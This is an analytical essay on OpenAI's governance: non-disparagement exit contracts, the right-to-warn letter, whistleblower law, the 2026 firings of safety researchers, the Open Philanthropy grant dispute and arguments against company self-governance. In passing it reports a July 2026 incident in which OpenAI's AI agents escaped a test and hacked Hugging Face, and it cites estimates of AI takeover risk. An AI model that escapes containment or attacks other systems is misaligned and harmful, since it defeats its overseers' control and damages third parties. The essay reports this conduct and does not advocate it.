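Kokotajlo's willingness to give up his vested equity is good evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right, since people can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief. He remained under a duty of confidentiality and did not describe particular incidents, so outsiders could not check his reasons. OpenAI later promised to leave everyone's vested equity alone, which presumably covered his too, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused to sign the exit agreement.

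A departing researcher's silence usually tells outsiders very little about how dangerous the researcher thought the company's work was. Some commentators argued that researchers who really believed their employer might cause human extinction would break a contract to say so. This would be a good argument if the researchers were certain of disaster and thought that speaking out would prevent it, but few of them were certain. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, and doubts that one more public warning would change much, can reasonably decide that a lawsuit would only waste time and money they could spend on the problem.

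### The right-to-warn letter

On June 4, 2024, less than three weeks after Piper's first article, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo, Hilton and former Superalignment team member William Saunders signed by name. Six of the OpenAI signatories stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked there. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

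The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation
- to support a culture in which staff can also raise concerns with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets
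- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

Any company would find the last commitment hard to accept, because it lets employees judge when the other channels have failed. The signatories tried to narrow it by agreeing that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees should try that first. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, also separates trade secrets, which a competitor could use to copy a system, from the much larger body of information that a company merely prefers to keep private. He wanted a process that did not require anyone to trust the company to handle concerns on its own.

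OpenAI responded that it welcomed debate and already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Both were internal, so they did not meet the request for a route to regulators and independent experts.

Other readers were disappointed by how little the signatories revealed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they called the company reckless without offering many details. *The Open Letter*, published by CASMI, a centre at Northwestern University, says its writer expected to read about bias, misinformation and loss of control over AI, and instead found a complaint about confidentiality agreements. The criticism is partly fair, because the letter is not evidence of any particular danger at OpenAI. But the signatories were explaining why they could not give such evidence.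 They would have had to break the agreements they were objecting to, which is a lot to ask.

They also wrote that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not be enough to change that. They gave no argument for this, but eleven of them had worked under the best-known such structure, OpenAI's.

They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection is insufficient because it covers reports of illegal activity, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. This still looks broadly correct. Sayidali and colleagues explain that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act does cover warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only when they come from government employees. Laws protecting private-sector workers mostly cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. If an OpenAI employee had foreseen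 that one of its models might break out of a test and attack another company, as happened in July 2026, they could have warned the government, but they would not have known whether the law would protect their job.

California's SB 53 covers AI safety warnings only if the risk is catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed which employees qualify. A Senate bill from Chuck Grassley would apply the broader federal standard to AI workers, and in June 2026 he and Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. As of August 2026, neither the bill nor the amendment had become law.

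### What the board could hear

The exit contracts restricted what former employees could tell outsiders more than what they could tell the board. The letter's signatories complained that they could not take their concerns to anyone "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". A company's board is part of the company, so on paper a former employee could probably still have talked to Toner or McCauley.

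In practice, people may not have risked talking to directors. McCauley had learned about the unapproved GPT-4 test in India only because an employee took her aside. Former employees should have been an even better source, since they no longer had a boss to fear. But under their contracts they still had a lot of money to lose, and OpenAI's managers could decide whether they could ever sell their units. Few people in that position would want to test whether a frank conversation with a director counted as disparagement.

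Current employees could also get into trouble for approaching the board, if Leopold Aschenbrenner's account is right. Aschenbrenner, one of the two Superalignment researchers OpenAI fired in April 2024, had written a memo warning that the company needed to protect its models and research secrets from spies, particularly Chinese ones, and he sent it to the directors after a serious security incident. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* quotes him as saying, "I got an official HR warning for sharing the memo with the board." Aschenbrenner also claims OpenAI told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again.

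This is his account. OpenAI's main stated reason for firing him was that he had leaked information by sharing a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months earlier. But an official warning for writing to the board would be a much bigger problem for nonprofit control than the exit contracts, because the directors were supposed to be in charge of the people issuing the warning. The directors did get this memo, but anyone who heard what happened to its author would have hesitated to send another.

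The directors' known complaints about Altman in November 2023 do not include the exit contracts, so the directors may not have known about them. They were entitled to ask for the company's standard exit papers. If they never asked, that counts against how they used their powers. If they asked and managers put them off, that supports their complaint that they could not rely on managers for information.

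### Which earlier judgments still stand

The contracts discouraged former employees from criticising OpenAI but left them free to praise it. This most weakens favourable judgments that relied on a lack of complaints. Many people left OpenAI between 2019 and May 2024, and hardly any accused it of neglecting safety. It was reasonable to cite this in OpenAI's favour at the time, but it now counts for almost nothing. The same is true of individual farewells. Saunders's "no comment" in February 2024 and Sutskever's warm message in May might have been sincere, but readers could not tell.

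The contracts also affect the argument over whether OpenAI's staff trusted Altman. Rob Bensinger thought the November 2023 revolt showed that employees trusted him enough to resist a poorly explained decision. Some surely did. But the employees who signed the letter had never been able to read what their former colleagues thought of the company, so even sincere trust was based on less information than it seemed.

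Many other judgments still hold because they did not depend on what former employees were willing to say. The 2016 bylaws, the caps on investors' returns, the count of votes on the board and the employees' share sale are all matters of record. Levitz's argument that one careful company cannot slow an industry is about competition, so it would be just as strong if every former employee had spoken freely. Sutskever, Murati and the former directors gave their main accounts under oath, well after OpenAI had given up the practice.

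Criticism that people made despite the pressure also stands, and if anything deserves a little more weight. This includes Leike's posts and what Kahn's anonymous sources told him about computing power.

A former employee's silence does not necessarily mean they were secretly critical of OpenAI. Some people who knew the company well had mixed or fairly positive things to say when they were free to speak. Cullen O'Keefe said he was under no non-disparagement obligation to OpenAI, and he left without attacking it. Brundage, who resigned five months after the company dropped the agreements, recommended working there.

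### The dismissals of 2026

More recent disputes have put pressure on people who still work at OpenAI. In January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that hardly anyone in her position could prove retaliation, and that her coworkers will have noticed this.

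The firing of Korbak, Balesni and Wang that autumn drew much more attention. Forlini (2026) gives the fullest account in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July incident, in which its AI agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside research group that OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

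OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct in how all three handled information. It gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. On October 9 it added that an internal investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," it said, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026).

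The researchers gave more specific accounts. Korbak said OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. According to the researchers' letter, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Wang said she was told she was fired for opening an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting work and that the IT department had not removed it when she asked.

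The two sides may disagree more about how to describe what happened than about the facts. OpenAI could have fired Korbak for telling METR too much and sincerely consider this an information security matter, even if Korbak told METR only what he thought an auditor needed. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which any company would have good reason to protect. But an audit isn't very independent if the company can fire its own staff for being too open with the auditor and never explain where the limit was.

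Critics thought the timing was revealing because Greg Brockman had signed a White House accord two days before the dismissals. The accord's commitments for AI companies included working with an independent auditor or evaluator. Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argue that under voluntary rules a company will share what suits it and hide the rest. They are not neutral, since they help AI whistleblowers, and they had no special access to OpenAI's evidence. Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand an explanation.

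The law probably would not treat the fired employees as whistleblowers. In a post that Nolan quotes, Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, wrote that California protects people who report to the government or inside their own company, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. He doubted that it should protect the latter. He added that this did not make the firings right, and that he would wait for more facts.

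The three researchers worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see. OpenAI replied that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

Balesni said he had been working with OpenAI's executives and board on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models' reasoning understandable to people. If so, the company fired one of the few safety researchers who dealt directly with the board. This matters for nonprofit control because, even if OpenAI had a good reason to fire him, the directors now depend a little more on what its executives choose to tell them.

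## The dispute over Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant and board seat

In May 2024, as safety researchers were leaving OpenAI, some AI-risk writers criticized people in their own circle who had helped the company early on. They mainly criticized Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned with AI risk, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and got a seat on its board. Stephen Fowler, a LessWrong user, argued that everyone involved in recommending the grant should lose their influence over AI safety.

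### What the $30 million was for

Open Philanthropy (2017) described the grant as general support of $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, close study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and much less from the money.

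Open Philanthropy reasoned that a few organisations outside universities and government were openly trying to build world-changing AI, and that they would be essential to making it safe. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fit that description. If such AI arrived within 20 years, sooner than Open Philanthropy expected, OpenAI could easily matter far more than any group that only studied the risks. The funder acknowledged that the grant was a gamble, saying it was willing to "invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact".

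Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely because it thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret. By 2017 it knew of no clear disagreements and considered OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned with us".

Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations, but a reader on the effective altruism forum complained that it seemed not to have engaged any adviser likely to criticise OpenAI. Someone who thought the grant was a good idea conceded that the public explanation did not reflect well on Open Philanthropy.

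### What became of the seat

Karnofsky left the board in the autumn of 2021, on a date Loeber could not establish, because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, was helping to start Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, had joined the board on September 8. Loeber speculates that Karnofsky might have endorsed her as his replacement. That is plausible, but the only support seems to be a forum user who had heard that Toner was meant to replace him.

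By 2021, Open Philanthropy apparently had no right to choose an OpenAI director. Some people say it had bought Toner's seat, but Gwern doubted this and contacted the funder, which confirmed that it had let the arrangement lapse after the first three years. Karnofsky could still have recommended Toner, as any director could, but the rest of the board was free to refuse.

Very little is known about what Karnofsky did with the seat. The forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* contains two claims about it that outsiders can't check. A commenter who had talked to Karnofsky, and who referred to Open Philanthropy as "we", said he had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging OpenAI's leaders to think about them. Another user remembered hearing that the seat had led to positive changes, which a confidentiality agreement kept secret.

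The public record of Karnofsky's term is unflattering. He was a director in 2019, when OpenAI created the capped-profit company and, by Kwon's account, introduced the clause threatening employees' vested equity. When asked in 2022 about OpenAI's exit contracts, he replied, "I don't know whether OpenAI uses nondisparagement agreements; I haven't signed one." If he didn't know, he spent about two years on the board without learning of them, even though he had joined to oversee governance. The board's discussions are private, and he may have opposed parts of the 2019 arrangement or won some of its better features, such as the voting rule for directors with a financial stake.

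### Fowler's argument

Fowler set out three premises:

1. It is increasingly clear that OpenAI does not put safety ahead of making its AI more capable.
2. This was the default outcome. People and companies rarely turn down huge profits and power, so outsiders should distrust altruistic promises that will later be lucrative to break and hard to enforce.
3. People who face no repercussions for terrible decisions have no "skin in the game".

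He concluded that those who had recommended the grant "shouldn't be allowed anywhere near AI Safety decision making in the future". He named Karnofsky and Christiano, and wanted objective third parties to re-examine potentially every major decision they had helped make. He admitted that he knew nothing of Open Philanthropy's internal workings. When a reader asked who the "objective" reviewers would be, he dropped that requirement and agreed that people who had predicted the problem at the time would be a better choice.

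Few commenters disputed the first premise. The objection to the second was that OpenAI was purely a charity in 2017, with no investors and no profits to turn down. Fowler answered that anyone funding a group whose stated goal is to build AGI should be exceptionally cautious, because success would bring enormous wealth or power whatever the group's legal form. I think most people who have read the founders' warnings about AGI would have to agree.

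Fowler's conclusion doesn't follow from his three premises. One commenter mostly accepted all three but pointed out that a company can be hard to influence and still be worth trying to influence. Fowler needed a further premise, that the grant was so obviously bad in 2017 that its backers must have poor judgment. When the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris suggested this to him, Fowler agreed that it was what he meant.

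He supported this view by arguing that the board's failure to remove Altman showed the seat had given Open Philanthropy little influence. He also thought the grant had helped OpenAI look safer than it was, had probably led people to work there, and might have brought dangerous AI closer. He calculated that $30 million could instead have funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the alignment research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, for roughly a decade at its 2017 budget, or about four years at its 2020 budget.

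### Whether the seat nearly paid off

Shlegeris replied that when the board fired Altman, prediction markets gave him a substantial chance of staying fired. He argued that if Altman had stayed fired, Fowler would not have called the grant's effect on governance underwhelming. Fowler moved slightly towards this view, but thought Open Philanthropy should have known far more than an ordinary bettor because of its close relationship with OpenAI.

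Both of them were judging the grant by the firing, which makes sense only if the grant helped put Toner on the board. The four directors who fired Altman needed her vote. If she would have become a director anyway, the grant deserves neither credit for her vote nor blame for what followed. If Karnofsky did bring her in, Shlegeris has a good point, though removing Altman would not have guaranteed a safer OpenAI. On November 18, 2023, the day after the firing, a forum user who still thought the grant had been a good bet worried that Altman and Brockman might found a less careful laboratory, or that they might return and remove the safety-minded directors, which is what happened.

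Another commenter thought $30 million was a reasonable price for a seat at what became the leading AI company, and that the mistake was losing it. This person counted about half the board as caring about AI safety at the start of 2023 and nobody a year later, and saw no real fight to prevent the change. The complaint is more convincing about 2020 than about 2023, because by November 22, 2023, the directors had almost nothing left to bargain with. In 2020 Open Philanthropy could at least have asked for a lasting right to nominate a director, so that the seat did not depend on one man whose future in-laws worked at the company. OpenAI might have refused, since it had Microsoft's money by then and another $10 million a year would have been little incentive.

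Another explanation in the thread was "evaporative cooling", in which the people most worried about safety leave first, so those who remain are less worried on average and the next worried person has fewer allies. Suppose that 30 of 100 researchers put safety first and half of them quit. Their share falls from 30% to about 18%, even though nobody has changed their mind. The people who left to found Anthropic fit this pattern, and their departure also led Karnofsky to leave the board. But evaporative cooling cannot explain how the trouble started, because the first people to leave must have had some other reason.

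### Whether OpenAI needed the money

Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, before the firing. He accepted that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, which is bad if nothing else changes. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. He also distinguished the grant's effect from OpenAI's overall effect on the world, since much of the grant's purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in OpenAI's early decisions. A circulated transcript garbles his overall verdict, so it is unclear whether he ranked the grant among Open Philanthropy's better ones.

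His distinction matters less if the money itself made a large difference. The grant was a large share of OpenAI's funding, even though Open Philanthropy expected the money to be the less important part of the deal. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses, so it spent about $32 million in total, and Open Philanthropy's $10 million covered roughly a third of that. Gwern's 2017 guess of about $9 million a year, at which the grant would have paid for more than three years, was much too low. The full $30 million is about 23% of the $130.5 million that OpenAI's nonprofit raised from donors over its whole history.

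The commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* who spoke for the funder's side nevertheless put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". Without it, OpenAI would most likely have looked for investors and created its for-profit company somewhat sooner, or its other backers would have given more. Altman's attitude was that Open Philanthropy was welcome to join, "no worries if not". Gwern thinks Altman could have covered the sum himself.

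If that account is right, the grant may have kept OpenAI a pure charity for longer, which would count in the grant's favour. But the commenter also relied on the founders' pledges, and most of that money never came, so $10 million a year was more useful to OpenAI than the commenter thought.

A sceptic in the discussion offered a simple model of research funding in which each $1 million buys one draw from an urn, with a 1% chance of a breakthrough impressive enough to attract big investors. With $30 million alone, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. With $100 million already in hand, the chance is 63%, and the extra $30 million raises it to 73%. In this model, the grant matters less the more money OpenAI had from elsewhere, but it still improves the odds. The commenter on the funder's side called this a bad analogy and, citing experience on the board of Vicarious,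 another AI laboratory, said that investors will pay for a good story and smaller milestones.

### Judging the bet by what people knew in 2017

Opinions of the 2017 decision to make the grant changed with later news about OpenAI. When OpenAI announced its 20% computing pledge in July 2023, a forum user wrote that the grant seemed to have paid off. By May 2024, Fowler thought it was obviously terrible.

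People can learn little about a bet like this from its result, as a rough example with purely illustrative numbers makes clear. Let one unit be the good that $30 million would have done elsewhere. Suppose that if OpenAI becomes a leading laboratory, a board seat has some chance of greatly improving its safety, worth 100 units, and the grant has a separate chance of doing serious harm by speeding up AI, worth minus 20 units. If OpenAI never becomes a leading laboratory, the money is wasted.

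| Illustrative estimate in 2017 | Supporter | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI becomes a leading laboratory | 25% | 25% |
| If so, the seat greatly improves safety (+100) | 10% | 5% |
| If so, the grant does serious harm (−20) | 20% | 20% |
| Cost of the money | −1 | −1 |
| Expected value | +0.5 | −0.75 |

The supporter's figure comes from 0.25 × (0.10 × 100 − 0.20 × 20) − 1. The two people disagree about only one number, by five percentage points, but that difference determines whether the grant was worth making.

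Suppose OpenAI becomes a leading laboratory and the seat achieves little. The supporter gave this outcome a 90% probability and the sceptic 95%, so someone who had thought each equally likely to be right should now favour the sceptic by about 51 to 49. The same failure would shift the odds to about 70 to 30 if the supporter had predicted a 60% chance of success, but Open Philanthropy predicted only a "relatively small chance".

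This defence could excuse almost any failed long shot, so the reasoning behind the bet also needs checking. A commenter on Fowler's post said the best evidence that the mistake was foreseeable would be people who had called it a mistake at the time, and some people had. In April 2017 the blogger Ben Hoffman, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, noted that Open Philanthropy was giving OpenAI more than its recent grants to four AI safety organisations combined. He argued that if OpenAI's research led towards superintelligence, a credible rival would push DeepMind to hurry and skimp on safety, and if it didn't, OpenAI would draw money, talent and attention away from alignment. He added in the comments that private assurances from insiders were worth less than institutional incentives, which is close to Fowler's second premise.

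Ben Hoffman's readers had decent answers. Google Brain and Facebook's AI laboratory were already competing with DeepMind before OpenAI existed. One reader thought AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, did far more to set off a race in Asia. Another said that safety-minded staff, and now Karnofsky, had already turned OpenAI away from publishing everything. Hoffman himself thought OpenAI's work was more likely not very relevant to superintelligence, which now looks wrong. Well-informed people disagreed in 2017, so Fowler's "obviously" was unjustified.

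When Open Philanthropy published its case for the grant, it did not discuss whether its money might speed up dangerous AI. It stated that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial on its own. A critic raised the problem within weeks, and a funder worried about AI could have anticipated it. The omission was a fault by the standards of 2017, whether or not Altman was later reinstated.

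Yudkowsky (2025) later made a broader criticism of Open Philanthropy in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, writing that it and its allies had badly misjudged when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to end in ruin, and that their beliefs on both questions controlled funding. On timing, he cited a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher, that put the median date for AGI 30 years away. He presented these claims as his belief and asked others to fact-check them.

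The criticism of Open Philanthropy's views on AI timing barely weakens the case for the 2017 grant, because the funder justified it by the possibility that AI would come early. If anything, someone who expected AGI sooner should have valued the board seat more and tried harder to keep it in 2020. The criticism of its views on catastrophic risk is more damaging, because the likelier a catastrophe seemed, the more Open Philanthropy should have worried that it might be speeding up the work.

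Commenters also argued about what should happen to people whose bets fail. One feared that forcing them out would discourage funders from risky but worthwhile projects. Another replied that the aim was to think less of people who had reasoned badly, not to punish bad luck. A third observed that hardly anyone gets blamed for ignoring a good opportunity, so timid funders look wiser than they are. The most usable suggestion was to judge leaders by how they had treated their critics. Under this test, somebody who said "this is a tough call" and listened deserves more patience than somebody who used their position to drown out the other side. Open Philanthropy does fairly well by that standard, because on its 2017 page it acknowledged past disagreements with OpenAI and said it expected more.

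### The quarrel over the inside game

Fowler's post reopened an older argument about the "inside game", the strategy of reducing AI risk by funding, joining or advising the companies that build AI. The grant was only a small part of that argument. One commenter asked why Fowler cared so much about $30 million when large numbers of people had spent years at OpenAI making its models more capable. In an earlier forum discussion, a defender of the grant guessed that staff with effective altruist or similar motives had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. That was higher than most people's estimates, and the defender thought the grant was not the reason most of those staff worked there. Still, if the guess is roughly right, the funder's apparent endorsement of OpenAI could have mattered more than the money it gave.

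A commenter who had publicly opposed the inside game since 2018 said they had predicted that it would fail because of the companies' incentives and do wider damage through conflicts of interest. According to another comment, the strategy had "deeply eroded trust in community leadership" and many of those involved should be let go, but most people who would disagree were bound by confidentiality or did not want to criticize Anthropic. Others in the thread wondered whether Christiano and Dario Amodei had signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when they left.

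The grant's defenders stood by the decision. One wrote that having tried the inside game still "looks pretty good", although some particular decisions had meant missing better opportunities. Another could not see how anyone would get aligned AI without people inside the laboratories, where the models are. A third thought the grant had probably done more harm than good but had been a great idea at the time.

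The incentive argument explains well why insiders could not make OpenAI give up a great deal of money. It explains much less about changes that would have cost the company little, where insiders had mixed results. Toner and McCauley discovered from inside that OpenAI had bypassed its own safety reviews, which no outside critic could have done. But directors with safety concerns sat on the board for years while the exit contracts were in use, and OpenAI dropped its threat to employees' equity only after a journalist exposed it. Outside pressure also cost less than Open Philanthropy's grant.

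Christiano, whom Fowler wanted kept away from AI safety decisions, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly, and he asked the world to judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results", not by his presence.

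Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board repeats the strategy of trying to influence the company from inside, but with less of the silence that critics of the 2017 grant complained about. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November he said publicly of the laboratories' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now." He would still need a majority of the directors to agree before the board could order OpenAI to stop.

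## The former directors' case against company self-governance

On May 26, 2024, six months after losing their seats on OpenAI's board, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley published an article in The Economist, *AI firms mustn't govern themselves*. They had joined the board hoping OpenAI could show other companies how to govern themselves, protecting the public through their own boards, charters and policies rather than outside regulation. Their experience changed their minds, and they wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

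The former directors thought that if any company could have governed itself, OpenAI would have, because a charity controlled it and its mission put the public ahead of investors. Editor & Publisher reported that they described the firing as an attempt to "salvage" this system, and Business Insider reported that they stood by the decision. But they now wanted governments to regulate AI companies, starting with rules that would let officials see what the companies were building and what had gone wrong.

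The two defeated directors have an obvious interest in this conclusion, because their own mistakes mattered less if no board could have won. But others had already reached it. Within a week of Altman's return, Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) argued in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* that a society wanting to slow AI down would need "top-down government regulation". A month after the firing, the AI ethics researcher Rumman Chowdhury wrote in *How to Build Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that companies cannot police themselves, and that OpenAI's new board looked like any other technology start-up's.

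### The new directors' reply

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board when Toner and McCauley left, replied in The Economist four days later that they did not accept the former directors' account. They pointed out that the WilmerHale review, which they had commissioned, found no AI safety concern that warranted Altman's removal, according to Benzinga's *Larry Summers, Bret Taylor Defend Sam Altman As 'Highly Forthcoming'*. They also said that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" and that the board was taking proportionate steps on safety, as Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) reports.

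The reply is accurate about WilmerHale but only partly addresses the complaint. Toner and McCauley had written that Altman's behaviour "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols", not that OpenAI was selling a dangerous product. Altman might also have been frank with the new directors but not the old ones, especially after losing his job for a week over the matter.

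Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, defended the old board's good faith. He pointed out that its members gave up their seats and restored Altman rather than let the company dissolve, and that people who wanted to destroy OpenAI would not have done this.

Even if Taylor and Summers were right about Altman, Toner and McCauley could still be right about self-governance. Even an honest chief executive faces pressure from investors, and outsiders had to take the new directors' word for what the review had found. Fortune (2024) reported the same week that OpenAI had created a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical safety decisions. Its members included Taylor, D'Angelo and Altman, so the chief executive was helping to supervise his own company's safety. Altman left the committee that September.

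### The argument in three steps

Toner and McCauley wrote a short newspaper article and did not spell out why profit must win. Legal scholars have since supplied most of the missing reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. Building AI at the front of the field costs far more than donors will give, so a laboratory needs investors.
2. Investors, and employees whom the company pays in equity, gain the means to resist the board when it stands between them and a profit.
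3. Nobody outside the company has both the power and a reason to hold the board to its mission, so under enough pressure it gives way.

If all three claims are true, better directors could not have saved nonprofit control at OpenAI, because they would have either lost later or given in without resisting. But the claims do not apply equally to the 2015 charity and the 2019 arrangement, and the evidence for them is uneven.

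### Whether only investors could pay

Microsoft's $13 billion was about 100 times what the charity ever raised from donors. More energetic fundraising would not have closed that gap.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review, considers whether unusual kinds of debt could hold a company to its mission. A company can issue a bond that it need not repay if it meets a social goal, so that abandoning the goal costs its shareholders money. Or it can borrow at a low interest rate, on the condition that the debt turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute everyone else's stake. Either instrument would bring in cash to pay staff and suppliers without giving them equity. But buyers would be hard to find, because ordinary people who might accept a lower return for a good cause cannot easily invest in a private start-up,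 and few wealthy investors will accept a lower return on billions of dollars.

The claim about money is mostly right for private capital in 2019. It leaves out governments, which can fund projects that will never make a profit, but a government that funded OpenAI would presumably have wanted a say in running it.

The high cost of AI is an argument against the 2015 charity only if the charity had to stay at the front of the field, as its founders believed. A smaller laboratory could have run on donations alone, studied other companies' models and kept its board firmly in charge, but it would have given up its main purpose.

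Mission-driven control can last when a company has no outside investors. At the German engineering group Bosch, a charitable foundation holds about 94% of the equity and a separate trust holds 93% of the votes. Mozilla and the clothing company Patagonia also answer to bodies with a mission and have no outside investors. But all three could fund themselves through sales, while OpenAI in 2019 had no product that could pay for the computers it wanted.

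### How equity became power over the board

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way a public company loses its social commitments. For example, a bidder might offer shareholders a high price for a clean company that it plans to make dirtier and more profitable. Each small shareholder might prefer the company to stay clean but knows that one vote will hardly affect the result, so they accept the offer. Directors who want to keep control anticipate this and make the company dirtier themselves.

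Their remedy was to take power away from shareholders and give it to a protected board or a controlling owner. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic both did something like this. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that the danger came from "superstakeholders" rather than ordinary shareholders. Superstakeholders are employees and suppliers who hold equity and whom the company cannot do without. An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell their shares, but OpenAI's researchers could stop the work by leaving. Altman had also acknowledged to an interviewer that OpenAI would be practically paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

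Equity also changes which risks people want a company to take. Suppose a product launch has an even chance of tripling the company's value or wiping it out. The launch raises the expected value of a share by 50% (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5), so a shareholder may well favor it. A lender or a salaried employee faces the same chance of disaster but gains little from success.

OpenAI's staff had a great deal to gain. Investors valued the company at $29 billion in 2023 and $80 billion in February 2024. After the firing, some investors considered marking its equity down to zero. The cap on returns was too high to make much difference. If the 100-fold cap for OpenAI's first investors had applied to all of Microsoft's $13 billion, Microsoft could have made $1.3 trillion before reaching it.

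This is a good explanation of November 2023, although the chapter includes acknowledged speculation about what happened inside OpenAI, and employees also signed the letter out of loyalty or fear of a collapse. The explanation is an argument against the 2019 arrangement specifically, because the original charity's staff had no shares to lose.

OpenAI could have tried tying its employees' shares to safety. Some companies award executives more shares after three years if they meet environmental or diversity targets, and an AI company could reward staff for avoiding accidents in the same way. But somebody has to measure safety, which is hard, and whoever does it gains great influence over everyone's pay. Research on existing schemes found that executives nearly always hit their targets. Three years is also a short time if the danger is a system that may not exist for a decade, and few researchers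 would accept a job that made them wait ten years to be paid.

Companies with charitable owners have kept outside investors for decades without this trouble, and Fried and Reiter (2026) explain convincingly in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* why this doesn't contradict the argument. The trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey exists to support a school, so its duty is to keep the money coming in, which is what other shareholders want too. The foundation behind Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, needs profits too, to fund medical research. OpenAI's charity, by contrast, might have to tell its company not to sell something. The Danish record that McDonnell and Rozenshtein cited therefore shows that a charity can own a business successfully, but not that it can regularly overrule investors about profit.

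### Who would hold the board to its mission

The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita (2024) doubts that a corporate social purpose can be enforced even when a board is perfectly protected from investors, because protected directors are as free to neglect the mission as to pursue it.

A donor could try to prevent this with a detailed contract that forbids, for example, selling the charity's technology to commercial firms or awarding stock options to executives. But no contract can specify when to fire a chief executive or how to weigh safety against revenue in unforeseen cases, and a company bound by too many rules could not compete. The board therefore needs wide discretion. The outcome then depends on the directors' characters, which outsiders can't see.

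Outsiders could rarely take OpenAI's directors to court. Delaware law does not let donors sue to enforce a charity's duties, and Tallarita thinks state attorneys general are too busy to police nonprofits properly. He suggests that AI companies disclose as much as listed companies do, and give some outsiders the legal power and a financial incentive to enforce the mission. He concedes that designing such an incentive may be impossible.

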